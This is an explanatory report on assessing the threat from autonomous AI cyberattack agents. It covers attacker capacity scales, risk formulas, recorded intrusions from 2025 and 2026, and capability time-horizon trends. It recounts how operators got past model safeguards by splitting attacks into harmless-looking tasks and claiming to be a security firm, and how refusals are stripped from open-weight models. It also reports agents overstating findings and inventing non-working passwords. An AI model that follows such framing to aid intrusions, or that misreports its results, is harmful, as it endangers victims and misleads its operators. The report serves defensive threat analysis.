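# Threat assessment for autonomous cyberattacks: who could launch them, against what, and when

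## What is an autonomous attack agent, and what must a threat assessment of one answer?

An autonomous attack agent is an AI model connected to software tools and a control program that plans and carries out steps of a computer intrusion by itself. Criminals and states can use such agents to steal data, extort money or disrupt services, and security firms use very similar ones to test their clients' defences. A threat assessment is a judgement about who is likely to attack, what they could attack and how soon. Defenders use it to decide what to protect first.

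### The attack chain

In an invented example, an intruder attacks a food distributor with 200 employees and a warehouse of chilled goods. The intruder starts with reconnaissance and learns which remote-access product the staff use to log in from home. The product has a flaw and the company has not installed the fix, so the intruder gains first access to one office computer. That computer holds nothing of value, so the intruder moves through the internal network, finds an administrator's password in a shared folder, and uses it to reach both the customer database and the computer that runs the refrigeration. The intruder then copies the database, locks the company's files and demands payment.

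This sequence is the attack chain, which security professionals often call the "kill chain". Each stage depends on the ones before it, so the defender can stop the attack at several points. Installing the fix would have kept this intruder out, and even after a break-in, having the refrigeration on a separate network would have kept the food cold. Real campaigns are messier. Attackers typically combine several techniques, in sequence or in parallel, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND.

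The flaw in the remote-access product is a vulnerability, and code that takes advantage of it is an exploit. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (2025), an assessment by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reserves the term zero-day for flaws with no security fix available. Once the vendor issues a fix, the flaw becomes a known vulnerability (or "n-day"), and attackers must find systems that have not been updated. Many owners are slow to update. By May 2025 the time between disclosure and exploitation had already shrunk to days, and NCSC expected AI to shorten it further. The food distributor was breached through a known vulnerability, which an update would have fixed. Against a zero-day, it would have had to stop the attack at a later link in the chain.

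### From model to agent

A language model by itself only produces text, which a control program turns into action. The control program gives the model an objective and a record of events so far, and the model returns a proposed next step. The control program runs that step through a tool, such as a web browser or a command line, adds the result to the record and queries the model again. The loop continues until the agent reaches the objective or runs out of budget. An offensive framework packages the control program and the tools, so a user only has to supply a model.

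An assessor has to look at all of these parts because the same model can do much better under a better control program. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) lists planning errors and loss of context as the main ways offensive agents fail. Better record-keeping in the control program can plausibly reduce loss of context without any change to the model.

Agents also differ in how much a person does. With assistance, a human intruder attacks the food distributor and the model explains, drafts or advises. Under partial autonomy, the agent carries out whole stretches of the attack, while a person picks the victim, approves risky steps or helps the agent when it gets stuck. Under full autonomy, a person supplies an objective and the agent does everything from reconnaissance to the ransom note. In discussing accidents, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points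 out that people have fewer chances to intervene when an agent acts on other systems directly. An attacker's agent can also go wrong, for example by wrecking a network that its operator only wanted to spy on.

Published scales of autonomy divide this range into more levels, and the same level number can mean different things on different scales. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) has six levels, modelled on the levels of driving automation. At its Level 3, a system can execute complete attack sequences in specific, well-defined scenarios. At Level 5, it handles every security task in all conditions with no human involved, which the paper called an aspiration in June 2025. Four months later, *A Survey on Agentic Security* placed 39 of 47 offensive systems at Level 3, the highest level on its own scale, while most of the 35 defensive systems it examined were at lower levels and kept a person in the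 loop.

These two findings are compatible because the survey's top level seems to depend mostly on whether a system runs without human approval, whereas Level 5 in *Cybersecurity AI* also requires it to succeed everywhere. Autonomy and competence are separate properties. An agent may run without a human supervisor and still fail against any company that installs its updates, or it may be very capable but wait for permission at every step. Calling a system an "agent" doesn't establish that it is either autonomous or competent, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous.

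### Open-weight and closed models

Where the model runs determines who can stop it. People can use a closed model only through its developer's service, so the developer can watch for signs of an intrusion, block requests, suspend accounts, patch the model or withdraw it. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor how it is used.

Developers train both kinds of model to refuse harmful requests, but users can trick both into complying. With open-weight models, users can also switch off any safety filter that sits outside the model and retrain the model itself to remove its refusals, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes. People have already done this to thousands of open-weight text models. Developers cannot undo a release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research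 Priorities* (2026) concludes that prevention alone is not enough once weights are public. Its priorities include deliberately retraining models to test for worst-case misuse and developing tools to trace harmful models in circulation.

A threat assessment therefore needs to treat the best closed model and the best open-weight model separately. Safeguards can delay or expose an attacker who uses the closed model. It's safest to assume that an attacker who uses the open-weight model, or a closed model whose weights someone has stolen, has the model's full capability and faces no safeguards.

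### Measuring the attacker

Hackers range from teenage amateurs to intelligence agencies, so assessors need a scale. The most widely used one in this field comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which sorts attack operations into five operational capacity levels. The study was about the theft of AI models, but the levels describe attackers in general.

| Level | Operation comparable to | Time | Budget up to | Examples |
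|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies; also insiders |
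| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, with state resources | One year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest |

The levels classify operations, so one actor can appear at several levels. A skilled group is operating at OC1 when it launches untargeted attacks. The most capable states can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year and reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. Each level includes the capacities of those below it. RAND acknowledges that a single scale simplifies a lot, and OC3 is the clearest example. It groups a disgruntled employee, who has access but little money, with a criminal syndicate, which has money but little access, on the grounds that defending against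 either costs about the same.

Attack agents make the staff column harder to interpret. "Comparable to ten professionals" describes what an operation can achieve, and until recently the usual way to achieve that was to hire ten professionals. If one person with an agent can match them, that operation also belongs at OC3. Uplift, the difference between what an actor can do with an AI system and without it, is then a move from one row of the table to another.

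*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (Ee, Rosen and colleagues, March 2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), builds its central definition on this scale. A highly autonomous cyber-capable agent, or HACCA, can start and sustain an end-to-end attack operation at OC3 or above without human supervision. It would have to break into well-defended networks over weeks or longer, and keep itself running by setting up its own infrastructure, paying for computing power, and avoiding detection and shutdown. The report sets the threshold at OC3 because attacks at that level shift from opportunism to planned campaigns that can do strategic damage. No agent had met the definition when the report was written, although agents had already carried out significant portions of state-sponsored campaigns. The report's naive extrapolation gave 2028 to 2030 as a reasonable guess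 for when the first HACCA would appear.

The definition is useful for national planning, but it is demanding. An agent that needs a person to rent its servers and can only break into badly defended companies falls well short of a HACCA, yet it could still ruin the food distributor.

### Splitting up threat and risk

British protective-security guidance divides the likelihood of an attack into intent, capability and opportunity. *Risk assessment for personnel security* (2009), from the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), covers employees who turn on their employer. It defines intent as the attacker's determination to carry out the attack, capability as the skills, knowledge and resources to succeed, and opportunity as a combination of access and the vulnerability of the surroundings. These terms also apply fairly well to outsiders, except that an outsider must first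 gain the access an employee already has.

American guidance tends to begin with risk. FEMA's *Definition of Risk*, a training page of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, gives the common formula:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

The two schemes are compatible. *Role Based Protective Security Risk Assessment Guidance*, from CPNI's successor, NPSA, defines threat as a hostile actor's intent and capability. Opportunity then roughly corresponds to vulnerability, and consequence is the harm if the attack succeeds.

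Capability, intent and vulnerability need to be assessed separately because attack agents affect them unequally. An agent raises an attacker's capability but does not directly change intent, though it may tempt new attackers by making attacks cheaper. Vulnerability depends largely on the target. College of Policing's *Threat, vulnerability and risk* (2026), a guide for counter-terrorism planners, notes that many events can share one threat assessment while each has its own vulnerability. Likewise, two food distributors may face the same gangs with the same agents but differ in vulnerability because only one has installed its updates. High capability alone is also a poor guide to threat, since an intelligence agency that could run an OC5 operation probably has no interest in a food distributor. Bodeau, Fabius-Greene and Graubart's *How Do You Assess Your Organization's Cyber Threat Level?*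 describes adversaries by capability, intent and targeting, and warns that many show a mixture of levels.

Risk may not be a simple product of the three terms. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) endorsed a weaker statement, that risk is some function of them. Multiplying the terms can lead analysts to estimate each one separately, even though attackers choose victims partly by how weak they are. If an agent checks thousands of companies for one flaw, the threat to each company depends heavily on whether it has that flaw.

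The US Department of Homeland Security's *Risk Lexicon* (2010) gives an example of chained probabilities. Suppose staff fail to stop an attack 10% of the time, and security equipment then fails 30% of the time. An attempted attack succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. If the chance that anyone attempts an attack is 5%, the probability of a successful attack is 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.0015, or about one in 670.

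Those numbers are reassuring only if attempts are rare. With 100 independent attempts at 3% each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. Real attempts aren't independent, because defenders learn and one installed fix can defeat a whole batch. Still, an agent that is no better than a human intruder but cheaper to run could raise the risk a great deal, because attackers could afford more attempts.

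### A grid of actor, target and date

A threat assessment has to estimate the danger from attack agents separately for each combination of actor, target and date, because different combinations call for different responses.

If an opportunistic criminal uses an open-weight model against the food distributor this winter, nobody can cut off the model, so the company has to protect itself. The steps are routine and quick: install fixes, protect passwords, and keep backups that an intruder cannot reach. If the same criminal rents a closed model, the developer can also look for the pattern and close the account. A national electricity operator that a state agency is preparing to disrupt in 2029 may need years to separate its control systems from its office networks, so it has to begin while the cell still looks empty.

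RAND's feasibility scores fill in part of such a grid. Experts estimated the chance that an operation at each level would succeed with each of 38 attack methods against an average technology company with only basic security. For exploiting a known vulnerability, the estimate was 40 to 60% at OC1 and 60 to 80% at OC3. For finding and exploiting a zero-day, it was at most 20% at OC1 and 60 to 80% at OC3. The estimated gap in 2024 between amateurs (OC1) and syndicates (OC3) was therefore much wider for zero-days than for known vulnerabilities.

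The date of a threat assessment matters. RAND marked the methods whose nature could change very rapidly, including social engineering (tricking people into giving access) and password cracking, but did not mark zero-day discovery. A year later, NCSC judged that the most significant effect of AI would very probably come from finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them.

An assessment's time window can also mislead. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which underlies the UK's national risk register, sets a five-year window for accidents and severe weather but only a two-year window for malicious risks such as cyberattacks. Two years is a sensible limit for predicting what an adversary will do, but some protective measures take longer than that to put in place.

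The cells also change when defenders act. DHS calls it "threat shifting" when attackers respond to a deterrent by changing their timing, target, resources or method. If large food distributors harden their networks, some of the gangs will move on to smaller distributors.

### Words for probability

Most cells of the grid have no frequency data behind them, so analysts fill them with judgements, and readers need to know what the words mean. UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the probability yardstick that British intelligence analysts use:

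| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10 to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25 to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40 to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55 to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80 to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95 to just under 100% |

Analysts express likelihood in words because a figure such as 55% would suggest a precision that most intelligence judgements lack. They tie each phrase to a range of probabilities so that one reader doesn't take "realistic possibility" to mean one in ten while another takes it to mean two in three.

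NCSC judged it a realistic possibility in its 2025 assessment that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced threat actors by 2027, assuming that security measures lagged or did not change. This judgement is complete because it includes an actor, a target, a date, the condition on which the estimate rests and a probability. On the yardstick, "realistic possibility" means 40 to just under 50%.

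Analysts separately rate their confidence in an estimate as high, moderate or low, based on the quality of the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and fast-changing the subject is. Two analysts might both write "unlikely" about the same cell, one after studying dozens of recorded intrusions and the other after reading a single laboratory test of a model that its developer has since replaced. The second estimate deserves a low confidence rating, and a defender should expect it to change.

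## What have attack agents done in real intrusions so far?

In the 18 months since mid-2025, attack agents have helped people steal data from banks, government bodies and technology companies. In nearly all recorded cases, a person chose the victims and an agent then did much of the technical work. Over that time, the person's share of the work has shrunk, and ready-made software has let many more people run such attacks. A few agents have also attacked without anyone telling them to, which is a separate problem.

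### The first cases

The earliest well-documented case became public in August 2025, when Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, reported that an extortionist had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to find ways in, collect passwords and steal data at 17 or more organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The extortionist directed the intrusions throughout. Claude also analysed the stolen financial records to set the ransoms, which ran from about $75,000 to more than $500,000, according to Particle News' *Anthropic details AI driven extortion spree as it tightens safeguards on Claude*.

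In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign in which people did far less of the work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code to attack about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a handful of them.

The operators entered a target into their control program, which split the attack into small tasks that each looked like ordinary security work. They told Claude they worked for a security firm. Claude mapped networks, found flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. People approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours and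 human review took two to ten minutes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hackers Automate Cyber-Attacks With AI-Powered Claude Code* (2025) reported that a whole campaign had only four to six such decision points.

Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the volume and pace of activity. Activity peaked at several operations per second, far too fast for a person at a keyboard, so heavy automation is hard to doubt. The exact percentage is uncertain, and it measures how much of the work the agent did, not how much of it succeeded. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic also did not publish any technical traces, such as network addresses, that other firms could use to look for the same intruder in their own records.

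Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, a single attacker broke into nine Mexican government bodies. The firm Gambit Security analysed forensic material from the attack and published its findings on 10 April. The attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for everything from reconnaissance to data analysis, according to VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* (2026). Claude Code ran about 75% of the remote commands, and the breach exposed more than 195 million taxpayer records, according to ThreatCluster's summary, *AI-Driven Cyberattack Compromises Nine Mexican Government Agencies* (2026).

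That 75% looks close to the figure for the espionage campaign, but the attacker in Mexico personally directed every stage. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* (2026), an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), makes this point in arguing against claims of autonomy. An agent can run most of the commands while a person makes nearly all the decisions, so how often a person has to step in is probably a better measure of the agent's autonomy than the share of commands it runs.

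Some attackers used AI only to build their tools. One operator's server held data from more than 900 successful exploits, but conventional software had done the scanning and exploitation. The researchers who found the server told iTnews that Claude Code had helped the operator understand and repair that software (*Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op*, 2026). In May 2026 Google reported a more worrying tool, an AI-developed zero-day exploit.

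By July 2026 agents were working with less supervision. Security Arsenal's *China-Linked APT Deploys 8 Autonomous AI Agents Against Taiwan Government Network* (2026) relays findings by the Israeli firm Dream that suspected China-linked attackers ran eight agents on a Taiwanese government network for four days with minimal human oversight. The agents took control of 85 accounts, largely by guessing passwords. They also tried the more ambitious task of reviewing software code for flaws, but none of those findings led to a confirmed exploit. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* notes that standard testing could have found the flaws that did let them in.

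Anthropic's own cases show the same trend. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and what CyberScoop (2026) called an "exploit foundry" run by Chinese undergraduates. Anthropic wrote in the report that people now often oversaw attacks instead of carrying them out by hand, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

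### ARTEX and the autumn of 2026

The espionage group of 2025 had to build its own control program, but offensive frameworks made that step unnecessary. SC Media's *HexStrike AI pentesting framework abused to exploit Citrix vulnerabilities* (2025) reported that about two weeks after HexStrike AI, an early framework, was released, criminals began discussing on forums how to use it against new flaws in Citrix network products. These discussions are weak evidence of actual break-ins.

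The evidence for ARTEX is much better. A Chinese security engineer released the tool for free in July 2026 for authorised security testing. The user connects a model and types a goal in plain language, and ARTEX's agents plan and carry out the attack. The engineer withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies kept circulating. In a notice of 13 November, the FBI warned that attackers had used ARTEX worldwide since at least August and that it let people with minimal expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026).

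iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) and Republic World's *China-Aligned Hackers Used AI Tool To Target Over 2,250 Cloud Environments Worldwide* between them list the main known cases:

| Attacker | Targets | Known result | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese speaker seeking money | At least nine South Korean banks | Personal data of about 67,000 people exposed | CrowdStrike, FBI, local media |
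| Storm-0940, a China-aligned group | More than 2,250 customers of ConnectWise | Successful sign-ins at more than 300; backup service offline | Microsoft, Huntress |
| Seven suspects, now under arrest | More than 90 organisations | About 8.2 million records stolen, mostly with ARTEX | South Korean police |
| Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group | More than 200 organisations in 14 countries | At least nine compromised | CrowdStrike |
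| Not attributed | About 80 businesses in Japan | None reported | Japanese investigators |

Vapor Panda's known success rate was low, at roughly one in twenty, but a group that can attack 200 organisations with few resources doesn't need a high one.

One person may have carried out the South Korean bank attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike, an American security firm, traced them to a single network address and found the attacker's files in open directories there and on a related server. ARTEX, an AI hacking tool, found the weaknesses and broke into specific services, mainly using a DeepSeek model. The attacker then asked Claude where people sell stolen Korean data. CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence in its profile of the attacker, and a man who answered the phone number it published denied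 knowing anything about the matter, according to The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (2026). The institutions lacked basic protections such as a second login step, according to the account of the FBI notice in IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* (2026).

The ConnectWise compromise is the best-known ARTEX case, but the agents' part in it is less clear. ConnectWise sells software to firms that manage other companies' computers. In October someone stole a credential for its Cloud Backup application, which had wide access to customers' live mailboxes and files on Microsoft 365. The thief could then sign in to customers' systems as the application. Huntress, the security firm that raised the alarm, initially confirmed unauthorised sign-ins at 162 customers, according to iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise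 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants* (2026). ConnectWise found no sign that anyone had reached the stored backups, but it switched off the service while it investigated, so customers could not restore data.

The peak of 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute quoted in many reports of the case came from a separate burst of password guessing against 327 accounts at eight organisations, and all of the roughly 151,000 attempts failed (Tom's Hardware, *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*). The successful sign-ins used the stolen credentials and ran at about 200 in four minutes. Huntress thought their order looked like "a script working from a target list", and an ordinary script could have done that part. ConnectWise has not explained how the theft happened, so outsiders cannot tell whether an agent carried out that decisive step. ARTEX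 may have mattered more elsewhere in the campaign. Microsoft found that Storm-0940 went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours at several organisations, although most of its targeting failed (The Vanguard USA, *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack*, 2026).

### Agents at work without supervision

Researchers at the security firm Check Point found ten ARTEX installations whose operators had left their full databases exposed. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) reports that operators typically set a goal and then did little more than ask about progress. In one campaign to steal cryptocurrency, the agents worked through 292 objectives, exchanged 400,791 messages and recorded 230 findings without further prompting.

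The campaign made no money. The agents found serious flaws, but they sometimes mistook a successful server response for a successful theft. These logs are the clearest evidence so far that attackers let agents work alone. The agents' mistakes may also explain why the spies of 2025 kept people involved, since someone had to catch the model's false claims of success.

In November 2026 Google described another highly automated system, a program its researchers found on an unsecured server. The program compares software before and after a security update, identifies the flaw, writes an exploit and launches it. Victim data on the server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites, according to TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* (2026). In August an attacker who probably used AI began exploiting two flaws in PaperCut, a print-management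 product, four days after their disclosure and hit hundreds of organisations. Google also confirmed live attacks with two other frameworks, CAIRN and PentAGI. It judged that these tools currently sacrifice stealth for speed, which makes attacks easier to detect, though defenders must still react in time.

Several firms have tried to count installations of these frameworks. Infosecurity Magazine reported alongside the NCSC advice of 24 November that Infrawatch had found 10,848 services on 8,105 machines running ARTEX and similar tools. Censys, which scans the internet, found 1,465 machines with an open ARTEX console. About 650 of them were in two blocks of identically configured hosting, leaving about 815 that looked distinct, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026). Some of the machines belong to legitimate security testers,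 Silas Cutler of Censys pointed out in UA.News' *More than 800 exposed systems with Artex tool found online*. Scans also miss installations behind firewalls. The counts roughly indicate how widely people have installed these tools, but they are a poor measure of how many attacks people have launched with them.

### What 832 banned accounts were doing

Case reports tend to cover the most spectacular attacks. For *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) took a broader sample from inside Anthropic. They selected 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 and that had enough detail to analyse. They summarised what each account had done and matched the techniques to MITRE ATT&CK, the standard public catalogue of attackers' methods, which gave 13,873 observations.

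Most of these people wanted help preparing attacks. About 69% used Claude to develop tools, mainly malware, while only 6.5% (54 accounts) used it to move through a victim's network. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six. Its risk score adds up the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the observed or potential impact. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. Anthropic also selected the accounts and designed the score, so the direction of the trend is more reliable than its size.

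All the observations fitted somewhere in the catalogue, but the catalogue has no entries for the behaviour that made the most dangerous accounts different. It covers individual techniques, such as stealing passwords, but not an agent that links the stages of an attack by itself, changes plan during an intrusion or executes the attack with no person involved. The espionage group of September 2025 received the maximum score of 100, although it used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. An analyst who ranked attackers by their number of catalogued techniques would therefore have underrated the group.

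### How far to trust the record

A developer sees only the misuse of its own models. Seven of the ten ARTEX installations that Check Point examined had no American model configured, so Anthropic and OpenAI would not have seen those attacks. WDBO reported that Anthropic has also said its published cases are the most notable ones rather than typical misuse.

AI help often leaves no trace in a victim's records, and Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) concludes that AI-assisted attacks are probably more common than any security vendor can prove. In one case, Sophos could establish AI use only because the attacker had left the development software on a device Sophos could examine. CrowdStrike, Check Point and Google likewise relied on servers that attackers had failed to secure. The public record therefore over-represents careless attackers, and a disciplined intelligence agency could have used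 agents all year without appearing in it.

Other distortions exaggerate the threat. Security firms sell protection, and announcing a first brings them publicity. Anthropic announced the first large-scale attack with little human involvement in November 2025, Dream's Taiwan case was described in August 2026 as the first fully autonomous operation against a government target, and a November headline called Google's findings the first fully autonomous attack. Figures also get exaggerated as people repeat them. Microsoft's figure of 2,250 ConnectWise customers counted those the attackers tried to reach, but some coverage reported it as the number they reached. The FBI's "under three hours" described the fastest intrusions, not the average.

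In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent claimed that Iran had used a Chinese model to carry out a cyberattack that shut down refrigerators in French supermarkets. He offered no evidence, and Chinese state media denied the claim, according to Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026). The attack was real and serious, but Bessent's claim isn't enough to count it as an agent attack, because politicians have their own reasons to blame AI.

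Overall, the record probably understates how many attackers use AI and overstates how much the agents achieved in the famous cases.

### Did the number of serious incidents rise?

National totals avoid some of these problems because agencies count attacks whether or not AI played a part. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025) and ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026) give NCSC's figures for two successive years:

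| | Year to August 2025 | Year to August 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 1,727 | 1,831 | +6% |
| Incidents needing NCSC's support | 429 | 337 | −21% |
| Nationally significant incidents | 204 | 80 | −61% |

On these figures, the most serious incidents fell by more than half while attack agents were improving quickly, but the last row is doubtful. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reports that NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, told the agency's 2026 conference that it was handling four nationally significant incidents a week, and that the rate had held fairly steady since the previous October. At that rate, NCSC would have passed 80 incidents in about 20 weeks. A change in how it classifies incidents could explain the mismatch, but the technology trade association techUK mentions none in its summary, *NCSC Annual Review*.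 RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026) reports that Horne has also spoken of more than 200 incidents in the year to May 2026. That figure covers critical infrastructure and its suppliers at any level of severity, so it doesn't settle the question.

Even the more reliable rows show no surge, and neither does the government's survey of businesses. In 2025–26, 43% of businesses reported a breach or attack, the same as a year earlier, and the share hit by ransomware fell from 3% to 1%, according to ITPro's *'Depressingly familiar'* (2026). This is decent evidence that AI had not transformed the overall level of attacks in Britain by summer 2026. It doesn't cover the autumn, because NCSC's year ended on 31 August, within two months of ARTEX's release and before the attacks on South Korean banks and ConnectWise.

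### Familiar methods, less human work

The CSIS essay from spring 2026 argued that AI was making existing methods faster, cheaper and more accessible without changing what attacks look like. CrowdStrike had counted 89% more attacks by AI-enabled adversaries in 2025 than in 2024, but most relied on existing techniques. The essay called autonomous attacks "largely aspirational" and said that people were still central to directing the work and checking the results.

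techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* (2026) reports that none of the AI use NCSC observed in real attacks had enabled a new class of attack. The frameworks in NCSC's November alert mostly exploit default or leaked passwords and badly configured systems. Google's patch-reading program is more sophisticated, but attackers were exploiting known vulnerabilities long before AI.

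The claim about autonomy is out of date. By autumn 2026, attackers were leaving agents to work through hundreds of objectives alone, and the software for doing this was free. People still chose the goals and were still badly needed to check results and turn stolen access into money. But an attack no longer needs a skilled operator at every stage, so many more people can attempt one. An organisation with a default password on a forgotten supplier portal may have been safe for years because nobody had time to look for it, but attackers can now leave that search to agents.

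The recorded harm so far is mostly stolen data, hijacked accounts and interrupted services. Destructive attacks are rarer, although Microsoft's *Threat intelligence* page describes agent-driven attacks in which an intruder deleted a victim's cloud resources. The closest case to physical disruption is the attack on French supermarkets, but AI's role in it remains unproven.

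## What can agents do in controlled tests, and how fast is that improving?

Controlled tests are a better guide to what the newest models can do than discovered attacks, which are mostly the work of careless attackers. Testers give an agent an objective, let it attack a system they own, and repeat the test as often as they need. In April 2026, the best agent completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network in three of ten attempts. By November, a newer agent was completing an attack on a hardened network every time, although nobody was defending it.

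### How to compute a time horizon

The most common measure of progress is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR, a research non-profit, set out the method for software work in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

Human experts first attempt each task, and the testers average the times of those who succeed (using a geometric mean, which limits the pull of a few very slow attempts). The model then attempts the same tasks, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. The testers fit a curve to the results:

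P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task, and β sets how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

Suppose a model has h = 3 hours and β = 0.7. It has an 80% chance of completing a 25-minute task, 50% for a three-hour task and about 27% for a twelve-hour task. Its 80% horizon is 25 minutes and its 50% horizon is three hours, so a horizon means little without its success rate. A three-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the agent works for three hours. It may finish in minutes, or fail at something a person finds easy.

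To estimate the trend, the testers plot the best model's horizon at each date, fit an exponential curve and read off the doubling time.

### Doubling every few months

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, applies this method to attack skills. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a "narrow suite" of self-contained tasks that each require the model to find and exploit a weakness in a target system. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. It mostly reports 80% horizons. The 80% horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, was 16 minutes.

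In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when developers began releasing "reasoning" models that work through a problem before answering. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, performed well above both trends. AISI could not tell whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

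Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, ran a separate study with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. It found that AI's offensive cyber capabilities have doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
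|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, attack tasks since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| AISI, attack tasks, estimate of November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Lyptus, attack tasks since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, attack tasks since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR's software tasks since late 2024, as calculated by AISI | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

The three estimates that start in 2024 used different tasks and still fall between four and six months, so the rapid growth is probably real. The exact rate is less certain. AISI's estimate nearly halved in the three months before its February calculation, although leaving any one model out of that calculation only moves the result to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

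Growth rates are also easier to compare across studies than the horizons themselves. Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, reported that the best models in June 2025 had a 50% horizon of 6 minutes, with a doubling time of about five months. Less than a year later, Lyptus estimated a horizon of about three hours for the best models. Together, the two figures would imply nearly five doublings in that time, much faster than either study's own trend. Peters's evaluations were single-shot, which probably explains much of the gap.

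### Where the measure runs out

A model's horizon depends heavily on how many tokens, the fragments of text that it reads and writes, it may use. AISI limits each attempt in the narrow suite to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare old and new models on equal terms, but it has also found that low limits make horizons look shorter than they are. In the Lyptus study, raising the limit from two million to ten million tokens lifted the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At the study's recent rate of progress, a gain of that size would take about ten months, so an attacker who can pay for more tokens can get some of the capability of future models early.

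The narrow suite also has too few long tasks. Only six take a human expert eight hours or more, the longest takes twelve, and AISI has few human timings for any of the six. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even under the cap. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt under the cap, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed it. The curve can locate a model's horizon only if the model fails some tasks, and these models failed almost none. Without the cap, AISI cannot calculate their horizons at all.

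Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities outside cyber are also getting harder to measure.

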